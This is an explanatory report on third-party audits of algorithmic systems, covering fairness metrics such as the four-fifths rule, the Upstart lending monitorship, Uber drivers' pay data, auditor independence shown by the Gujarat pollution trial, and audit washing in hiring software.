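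The specific check is the easiest to verify, since two competent auditors with the same data and definitions should get the same number. It is also the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can attach a penalty or a sales ban to a threshold. New York's law on hiring tools requires something close to this kind of check. But, as Guha and colleagues warned, a system can pass and still be unfair in other ways.

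"Bias" is too broad to serve as an audit criterion. In *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, Nonnecke (2024) writes that NIST has identified more than 50 types of bias in AI, and that correcting one may produce another. She argues that auditors must state which types they tested for and whether the correction caused new ones. Otherwise, readers may assume that a system found free of one type is free of them all.

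A legislature can turn a vague worry about pricing into a rule that an auditor can check. The Data Ethics Commission recommended strict limits on personalised risk assessment, as when an insurer sets premiums by monitoring how customers behave. It said that the data should have a clear causal link to the risk, and that the personalised price should differ from the non-personalised price by no more than a set percentage. The commission left the percentage open. Choosing it would be a hard political decision, which the legislature would make before any audit. If it chose 20%, a customer whose standard premium was €400 could pay no more than €480, and an auditor could check every bill against that limit.

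Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed and tried a procedure that takes the broad approach, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. It covers a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to its monitoring after launch. They call it "assurance" rather than "audit" because it examines how an organisation built the system as well as what the system does, and because they want it to help the organisation improve. Assessors interview everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, collect data, code and documents, and then rate each aspect of the system on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

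The system as a whole then gets one of four grades. The lowest means the assessors had too little access to judge it. The other three mean that it falls short of baseline expectations, that it meets them but lacks evidence of best practice, or that it also meets best practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it prevents a company from withholding evidence and still getting a respectable report.

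Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already withdrawn. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. At the firm, they found that managers had pushed for the tool largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

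Six practitioners saw a ten-minute presentation of the procedure. Most thought the procedure sound and usable, though one found it too high-level. Several wanted changes for companies that build on another company's model, such as a separate role for the "integrator". One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, which is a fair argument for making it compulsory.

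These findings are useful for understanding management, but they provide little evidence about social or economic harm. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they did not test the half of the procedure that deals with outcomes. They also did not interview anyone in need of housing. An assessor with only interviews probably could not award anything above the lowest grade. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies. Their funding came partly from NIST and the accounting firm PwC.

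The procedure's breadth is another difficulty because it gives every aspect equal weight, including whether the system fits the organisation's business model. That could matter a great deal to a manager but not at all to someone who has been refused a home. The procedure also defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another employee of the same organisation.

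Audits may work best with two parts. In the first, the auditor would apply a short list of specific criteria and give a pass or fail. In the second, the auditor would spend a fixed amount of time looking for anything else and report observations that the company must answer. The second part would carry no penalty, so vagueness there would do less damage. If several auditors kept reporting the same problem, the regulator could add a criterion for it.

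### How often

Canadian departments fill in the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before launch. They then review it on a schedule they set, though the government suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or operate in fast-changing conditions. Adding a capability or a new group of clients triggers a new assessment, but applying a security patch does not, nor does retraining a model without significantly changing how the system functions.

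The exemption for retraining is reasonable but risky. A retrained matching tool could be as accurate overall as before but grade older applicants lower. The provider would find this only by comparing results by age, so a law should require at least that comparison before a provider treats an update as minor.

Kim and colleagues recommend assessing a system after every stage of its development, or at the very start if money is short. In their two trials, staff had moved on, and one person struggled to remember work done long before. An early assessment might also have spared the firm the cost of building a tool that nobody wanted. But an early assessment can't replace a later one for the harms at issue here, because no applicant has yet received a grade and no shopper has paid a price.

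### The AI Civil Rights Act as a worked design

The AI Civil Rights Act, a US bill, shows how these choices might fit together. Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono introduced it in September 2024, and two civil-rights organisations helped draft it. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no successor has become law.

Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the bill would cover private and public systems that materially affect employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance, criminal justice, government benefits and several other areas. The FTC could add decisions of similar importance. Both the provider and the deployer would have duties.

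Before anyone used a matching tool, the provider and the employer would each have to evaluate whether any expected use could plausibly cause harm. A company that found a plausible harm would have to engage an independent auditor with no conflict of interest. The auditor would examine the tool's design, its training and the steps taken to reduce the harm. Since the company engages the auditor, it would presumably also pay for the audit.

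Once the tool was in use, the employer would have to check every year whether it had caused harm. If the employer found none, it would report this to the FTC. If it found some, it would have to hire an independent auditor to study matters such as disparate impact and the model's validity, and then send the provider a summary within 30 days. The provider would review all its customers' assessments once a year and consider whether to change the product. This review is valuable because a small employer with 30 applicants can't learn much from its own figures, while a provider with thousands of customers might see a pattern.

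The main weakness is that an independent audit takes place, before or after launch, only if the company's own evaluation finds harm or the prospect of it. A company may therefore avoid an audit by evaluating its system less carefully and reporting no harm. The FTC would at least receive the yearly reports and could question them. Random audits of companies that reported no harm would also help.

The bill's definition of harm is also narrower than its list of sectors suggests. A harm must be more than trivial and fall into one of three categories: an adverse effect based on a protected characteristic, one involving force, coercion, harassment, intimidation or detention, or one that infringes a constitutional right. A tool that graded people lower because of their age or race would qualify under the first. But if a faulty credit model refused good applicants more or less at random, the bill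 would not count the refusals as harm. The same would apply to shoppers who paid more in a randomised price test. To cover economic harm in general, the bill would need a fourth category for loss of money, work, credit or housing, with a minimum size for the loss.

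## How auditors measure discrimination and economic loss

If a law forbids adverse effects on one group, or sets a minimum size for a loss, auditors have to measure the effect or the loss. They can measure discrimination with a standard calculation, which goes wrong mainly when there are too few people or when data are missing. Economic loss is harder to measure because auditors must estimate what would have happened to people without the system.

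### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. If a hiring tool sends 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women to interview, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools rely on this ratio.

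In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, published guidelines under which federal agencies would generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example falls below that threshold, which is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made one group's applicants unusual. The guidelines also don't apply to age discrimination, which is the claim thousands of people have joined against Workday.

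The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards. Employers can still be liable for practices with a disparate impact. According to the commission's summary, which the National Law Review quoted before the vote, the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but a company that fails at 0.78 now has a better argument that the 0.8 threshold is arbitrary.

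The result also depends on which outcome the auditor compares. If a welfare system approves 98% of claims from one group and 90% from another, the impact ratio is 0.92, which is above four-fifths. But the system refuses the second group five times as often, at 10% compared with 2%. When a system approves nearly everyone, the auditor should compare refusals as well.

Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies were to look at the whole hiring process first, and usually to stop if the overall result showed no adverse impact. An auditor who did this at Barcelona's employment agency would probably have missed all five disparities.

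### What happens with small groups

An impact ratio is an estimate, and its precision depends on how many people the auditor can count. Call the numbers selected *a* and *b*, and the numbers of applicants *n*₁ and *n*₂. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

and the 95% interval runs from the ratio multiplied by $e^{-1.96 \times SE}$ to the ratio multiplied by $e^{1.96 \times SE}$. With 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men selected, the standard error is about 0.062. The interval is therefore 0.75 divided and multiplied by about 1.13.

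| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 400 of 1,000 | 6 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.38 to 1.47 |

With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the interval excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the interval includes 0.80, so the auditor can't be confident that the tool's underlying ratio is below four-fifths. With 100 of each, the tool could heavily favour men or slightly favour women. If only 20 women applied, adding 900 men does little to narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the women. With so few women, one more success among them would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.875.

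The four-fifths rule also produces false alarms when auditors ignore sample size. If a tool had an underlying selection rate of 35% for both sexes, and 100 of each applied, the observed selection rate for one sex would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen.

Auditors should therefore treat a result with a wide interval as inconclusive. The 1978 guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. A provider could pool its customers' data, but simple pooling can produce a disparity that doesn't exist at any individual customer. Suppose one employer selects half of its 800 male and 200 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 200 male and 800 female applicants. Each has an impact ratio of 1. Together, they select 42% of men and 18% of women, for a ratio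 of 0.43. The auditor should compare men and women within each employer before combining the results.

In very large samples, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax on the online lender Upstart, therefore also requires practical significance. It counts a gap in approvals only if the gap is more than two standard deviations from zero and the impact ratio is below 0.90.

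In 2021, Relman Colfax explained that it chose 0.90 over the more lenient 0.80 because a lender can adjust an automated model and predict the effects fairly precisely, while it is much harder to tell whether changing an ordinary hiring test would help. The threshold also prevents tiny side effects from blocking a large improvement. In the firm's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold for practical significance, the slight loss for women could rule out the new model.

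### Gaps in error rates

The impact ratio does not measure whether the tool's decisions were correct. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 of each could do the job well. The tool selects 300 men and 300 women, so the impact ratio is 1. But it selects 280 of the capable men and only 200 of the capable women. It has wrongly rejected 30% of the capable men and 50% of the capable women, an error-rate gap of 20 percentage points.

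The reverse can happen too. Suppose a job requires a licence that 500 of the men and 375 of the women hold, and the tool selects 80% of licensed applicants and nobody else. It selects 400 men and 300 women, so the impact ratio is 0.75 again, but it wrongly rejects the same share of licensed men and women. The auditor then has to ask whether the job really needs the licence. An audit that reported only one of these measures would miss a serious problem in one of the two cases.

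In a 2020 letter, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required Upstart to test its model regularly for adverse impact and for predictive accuracy by group, and to share the results. Upstart also checks whether the model overestimates the risk that members of a protected group will default.

Error rates are harder to obtain because the auditor must know the right answer. In *Gender Shades* this was easy, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Relman Colfax acknowledged that its data contained only approved loans. If an earlier model had wrongly classed good borrowers as risky, the mistake would not show up in the measured accuracy of the current model or any alternative. A lender could get some of the missing data by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, if it were willing to bear the losses.

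### When race or sex is not recorded

American lenders usually don't know an applicant's race or sex unless the loan is a mortgage, so the Upstart audit relied mostly on demographic estimates that the company already used for its own tests. Relman Colfax explains that Upstart knew each applicant's date of birth but inferred sex from first names, using government records and accepting a label only if it was at least 80% likely to be right. For race and national origin, it used surnames and addresses in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Someone with an estimated 50% probability of being Black and 50% of being white counted as half a person in each group. The monitor did not test for disparate impact on Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

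These estimates, or proxies, add an error that the 95% interval doesn't include and that more applicants wouldn't reduce. In the earlier example, the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women. If a name-based method mislabels 10% of each sex at random, the selection rate is 39% for people labelled as men and 31% for those labelled as women, so the measured ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.79. If the method mislabels 20%, the ratio is 0.84 and the tool passes the four-fifths test.

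If an auditor's mistakes in inferring race or sex are random and the error rate is known, the auditor can correct the measured gap. With two groups of equal size and a 10% error rate, the measured gap is 80% of the true gap, so the auditor divides a measured gap of eight percentage points by 0.8 to get a true gap of ten. To learn the error rate, the auditor needs a sample of people who have stated their own race or sex.

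A method that uses addresses to infer race is more likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas. If these people have higher incomes on average than other Black applicants, the people correctly labelled as Black will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and the audit could exaggerate the disparity. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race doesn't remove this problem.

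It is better to ask applicants directly for their demographic information and keep their answers from whoever makes the decision, though some will decline to answer. Auditors can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or an age, which requires no demographic records. These tests show whether the tool reacts to that detail, but not how real applicants from each group fare.

A law should also stop companies from benefiting when they don't keep records. The 1978 guidelines let agencies infer adverse impact if an employer had failed to keep the data and employed unusually few members of a group. American policy is now moving the other way. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the commission also voted on 8 December to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. The reports covered employees, not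 applicants, so auditors could not have calculated an impact ratio from them, but the commission had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's model predicts how likely a borrower is to default or to repay early. The company converts the prediction into an interest rate and rejects the applicant if the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that Upstart's use of data on borrowers' education led to higher prices for people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students. Upstart disputed this.

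In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to appoint Relman Colfax as monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), describes the firm as neutral and independent, but it provides for Upstart to sign the contract with the firm, so this was an invited audit. Upstart supplied data and details of its model that an outsider would not normally see.

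The monitor analysed applicants from the first quarter of 2021, giving each the same loan amount and term so that differences in their requests would not affect the comparison. The ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to white applicants' was below the threshold of 0.90. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Later data gave similar results for both groups. The monitor found no evidence that any single input to the model acted as a close substitute for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule out that combinations of inputs did.

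For interest rates, the monitor used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across everyone. It treated only values above 0.30 as practically significant. The parties' closing statement, published by Protect Borrowers (2024), says the monitor found no pricing disparities. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some disparities in interest rates, but none above 0.30.

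That difference could matter to borrowers. If interest rates had a standard deviation of six percentage points, a group could pay 1.5 points more on average and differ by only 0.25 standard deviations. Each borrower in that group would pay an average of $150 more on $10,000 owed for a year. A threshold of this kind helps auditors decide what to investigate first, but an audit for economic harm should also report the amount in money.

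Because of the gap in approvals, the monitor then searched for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would serve Upstart's business about as well with a smaller disparity. It tried many combinations of the existing inputs and settings. Two of the results show the choice Upstart faced:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
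| Increase in applicants accepting loans | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Fall in lenders' and investors' expected profit | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Monitor's view | Probably viable | Not recommended |

Both models would have improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have raised every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. The points are on Upstart's confidential scale of error. The profit figures are rough because they assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which the monitor knew to be false.

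The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much extra error was acceptable. The monitor calculated how much the existing model's average error would vary from one set of test data to another, and got a standard error of 10 points. It argued that Upstart had implicitly accepted variation of that size when it adopted the model, and should therefore also accept alternatives within 10 points, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

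Upstart preferred to run both models on the same data and measure the difference between them. For example, the existing model's error might be 500 points on one dataset and 520 on another, while the alternative's is 505 and 525. Each model's error varies by 20 points between datasets, but the alternative's is five points higher on both, so the difference is probably real even though it is much smaller than the variation.

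Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference exists, but it doesn't settle whether the difference is large enough to matter, which was the monitor's main concern. The monitor tested this with a simpler model trained on older loans. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of the later data. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously, partly because the alternative had been built using some information from the later loans.

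A weakness of the monitor's rule is that the allowance depends on how much testing is done. With 15 test sets instead of five, it would shrink from 10 points to about five. Model 2 would still have narrowly qualified, but more thorough testing should not by itself make a fairer model unacceptable. Fixing the allowance before the search would avoid this. Some lenders already do this and tolerate, for example, a 5% deterioration in a standard measure of accuracy.

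Upstart's requirement of equal performance would be very hard for any alternative model to meet, because developers have already tuned the existing model to score well on the chosen measure. Relman Colfax warned that under such a rule even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". The firm also acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, because no American court or agency had set a precise standard.

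Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the monitor finished. It adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. The audit improved Upstart's testing, but the public reports don't show that it led to more loans for Black applicants.

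### Estimating what people lost

The loss a system causes is the difference between what happened to someone and what would have happened without the system. Suppose a faulty credit model refuses someone a $10,000 loan at 10%, and she borrows the money elsewhere at 16%. If she repays it all after a year, she has lost $600 in extra interest. If nobody else will lend to her, the loss depends on what she needed the money for.

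In hiring, an auditor has to estimate economic loss from probabilities. Suppose a fault reduces older applicants' chance of getting a job from 10% to 6%, and the job pays £4,000 a year more than they would otherwise earn. The expected loss is 4% of £4,000, or £160 per applicant in the first year. For 10,000 older applicants, that comes to £1.6 million. But employers still fill the jobs, so other applicants gain roughly what the older ones lose. Adding up everyone's gains and losses might show almost no harm, so the audit should report losses by group.

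"Without the system" can also mean using a human recruiter, an older version of the software or the same tool with the fault repaired. A tool could discriminate less than the recruiters it replaced and still cause losses that a repaired version would avoid. The auditor should state which comparison the figure uses.

A randomised test gives the strongest evidence, because chance alone decides who gets which treatment. If a shop randomly charges half its customers $5.00 for an item and the other half $5.50, the second group pays 50 cents more because of the test. But the auditor still doesn't know what the shop would have charged everyone without the test. If that price would have been $5.25, the test saved half the customers 25 cents each and cost the other half 25 cents each. The Instacart investigation showed how much prices differed between shoppers, but not how much shoppers lost overall.

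Without randomisation, auditors can compare changes in a place that adopted the system with changes over the same period in a similar place that didn't. Suppose drivers' hourly pay falls from £20 to £18 in a city that introduces a new pay algorithm, and from £20 to £19 in a city that doesn't. The estimated effect of the algorithm is a loss of £1 an hour, since pay would probably have fallen by the other £1 anyway. The estimate depends on the assumption that pay in the two cities would otherwise have moved together, which the auditor can check against earlier years.

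Auditors can also compare people just above and just below a cut-off. If a bank refuses everyone who scores below 600, applicants with 599 and 601 points are probably much alike, except that only those with 601 get loans. Following both groups would show how much applicants near the cut-off lose when they are refused, but not how much someone with a score of 450 loses.

### What Uber drivers' own data showed

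In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined economic loss without Uber's cooperation. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of their data. The organisation obtained records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024.

Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

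The estimated loss depends heavily on what counts as an hour of work. Uber counts the time spent driving to a passenger and carrying them. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. By Uber's definition, average hourly pay after inflation fell from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after, or about 3%. By the tribunal's definition, it fell from £22.20 to £19.06, or 14%. Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these amounts.

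Averages for the whole sample can change because different people are driving, so Binns and colleagues also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the two years. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, and 93 of the 114 were worse off. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger fall than the one across all drivers. That doesn't match the inflation-adjusted figures, so the two comparisons may not be on the same basis. The number of drivers who were worse off is probably the more useful result.

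Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25%, as the company had said. But its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. It also tended to take a larger share of higher fares, which an average of percentages can hide. If a company keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £12 of a £30 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it has kept £13 of the £40 total, or 32.5%. The amount Uber kept per hour a driver spent on trips, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier period included the pandemic, so that comparison is imperfect too.

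*FairFare* (2025), a similar project in the United States, pooled data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Customers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, while drivers received an average of $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. These averages cover almost eight years, during which Uber changed its pricing at times it did not fully disclose, so they can't show how any one change affected pay.

The British study compares pay before and after dynamic pricing, but Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate its effect because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. In a group discussion, some drivers blamed low pay on a recruitment drive that had left too many people competing for trips. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because drivers who contact a campaigning organisation are more likely to have had problems with Uber. The change in how Uber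 divides fares is easier to attribute, since the company replaced a fixed share with a variable one.

The study's evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker than it first appears. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the model did worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. However, a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, which shouldn't have happened if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. Uber had also changed the meaning of some data fields in February 2022, and a similar change might explain the −54.

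A compulsory audit could answer some of these questions. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London before the rest of the country, so an auditor with the exact dates could compare drivers in places that had it with drivers in places that did not yet have it. An auditor with records for all of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers would not have to rely on volunteers. The data from individual requests had no common trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. They also had no usable figures on Uber's share for the year before the change.

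### Harms that have no agreed measure

The impact ratio can be misleading because it leaves out people who never apply. In the hiring example, suppose a discouraging advertisement keeps 200 women from applying, all of whom the tool would have rejected. The tool now selects 300 of 800 women, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.94 although no woman is better off. Relman Colfax gives a similar warning about lending, where marketing may screen people out before the model assesses them. The auditor can compare applicants with the wider population, but someone has to ask the people who stayed away to find out why.

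Other harms to people in the data have no obvious unit of measurement. Before choosing their measures, Binns and colleagues held a session with 15 drivers. One described turning down two jobs, then waiting and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" He felt he had to accept the next job whether it suited him or not, but the records would show only that he accepted it. Other drivers resented having no say in the new pricing, or found it awkward to ask passengers what they had paid. No ratio measures the loss of control over one's work, and putting a price on it would probably add false precision.

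The session also improved the measures the researchers did use. Drivers called the graph line that included waiting time "the real line", and their complaints about waiting led the researchers to study waiting time. In most months from 2023 on, the drivers in the sample spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. An audit that used only Uber's definition of working time would have missed this.

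Interviews and complaint counts can't show how common a problem is, particularly when the interviewees volunteered. If 30 older applicants and 10 younger ones complain about a hiring tool, the tool may be treating older people worse, more older people may have applied, or older people may be more willing to complain. An auditor can check the records to see which explanation fits, and can interview a random sample of applicants to reach people who didn't complain.

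## Who the auditors are, who pays them and how they stay independent

An auditor has to judge which outcome counts as favourable, how large a gap matters and what to compare a loss with. A company that chooses its own auditor can look for one who will decide these questions in its favour. If the company also pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to decide them that way.

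Suppose an audit firm earns $20,000 a year in profit from a client that sells a hiring tool. The client will leave if the tool fails the audit, but the firm expects to keep the client for five more years if the tool passes, so a pass is worth $100,000. A false pass has a 2% chance of coming to light and causing a scandal that would cost the firm $1 million, so its expected cost is $20,000. The firm therefore expects to be $80,000 better off if it passes a tool that should fail.

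Money can also influence an honest auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

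Concern for their reputations can keep audit firms strict, since a pass from a notoriously lenient auditor ought to be worthless, but only if the people who rely on the report can tell good auditors from bad ones and lose something when they get it wrong. An employer buying a hiring tool may mainly want a document to show a court, and rejected applicants have no say in the choice of auditor. Under those conditions, a reputation for leniency could help an auditor win business.

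### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Everyone involved thought the system was failing. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

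In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement, using all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
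| Fee | The plant negotiates and pays it | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, more accurate auditors earn more |

In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average fee stayed the same. Near the end of that year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old arrangement, without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

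Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. This suggests that auditors were inventing figures that would pass and still look plausible.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors under the new arrangement still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, when only 14% belonged there.

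Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new arrangement. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing an audit law, because the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than in the comparison group. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the board punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few comparison plants. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though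 Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. But all the auditors under the new arrangement got it at the same time, so this evidence isn't experimental. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without re-checks leaves room for bribes. Re-checks without random assignment still let auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, and random assignment with too low a fee leaves auditors unable to pay for the measurements.

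J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of this kind, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the board reformed its system in 2015 and now requires random assignment.

### How far the result carries over to AI

J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, calls it reasonable to assume that similar reforms, adapted to other audit markets, would produce similar results. Duflo and colleagues, however, warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their caution seems right for AI, because the trial relied on several conditions that may be missing there.

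Re-checking worked because two people can measure emissions from the same chimney. It could work even better for an AI audit with specific criteria, because applicant records stay the same, while a plant's emissions can change between visits. The regulator would have to make the provider keep a copy of the version of the tool the first auditor tested. But this kind of re-checking doesn't work for a general opinion that a tool is "fair".

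Gujarat's auditors also had a fixed list of pollutants and a numerical limit for each, so the main way to help a client was to falsify a reading. An AI auditor can help a client without falsifying anything, for instance by testing only for race and sex bias when the tool marks down older applicants. Assigning auditors at random would not prevent this if the company still set the audit's scope, so the regulator would also have to set a minimum scope.

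The penalties imposed by Gujarat's board mattered too. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. If nobody can act on an AI audit, a provider has less reason to fix the problems an honest auditor finds. Even with these penalties, around 30% of plants filed no audit, with no significant difference between the two groups.

Finally, most of the plants made textiles, so one qualified auditor could replace another fairly easily. But an auditor who understands credit models may know little about hiring tests. A regulator could still pick specialists at random from a list, but only if each speciality has enough of them.

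### Audit washing

A company can also mislead people with a narrow audit, even if every figure in it is correct. Two early audits of hiring software show how hard it can be to tell when this counts as audit washing.

HireVue sells software that assesses recorded job interviews. After a privacy group complained to the FTC in 2019 about HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, the company hired ORCAA, the audit firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces and that, according to the audit, its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. But ORCAA had examined only a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the facial analysis. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the report, argued that it did not support such a broad claim.

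In its defence, HireVue said that it no longer used facial analysis and that this had added little to its analysis of applicants' words. ORCAA audits particular uses of a system because it believes fairness depends on context. That approach is sensible, but HireVue's announcement gave people the wrong impression of what ORCAA had examined.

Pymetrics, another hiring company, asked applicants to play computer games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. It paid computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to check its claim that it tested its models against the four-fifths rule. They examined its source code and data, and concluded that it did. They did not examine whether people who did well in the games would be good at the job. When they published their findings in 2021, four of the eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including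 its chief executive, Frida Polli.

Critics objected to the payment, the shared authorship and the narrow question, but the researchers disclosed all three. Pymetrics had also let outsiders read its code, which few hiring companies did. The question was worth asking because a company that promises to test for bias may not do so. The audit would have become audit washing if Pymetrics had presented it as proof that the games chose good employees.

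A fairly simple safeguard in both cases would have been a law requiring any company that advertises an audit to publish the whole report and to state the audit's scope wherever it quotes the result. Readers could then have seen what the auditor had left out, though the law would not have guaranteed a better audit.

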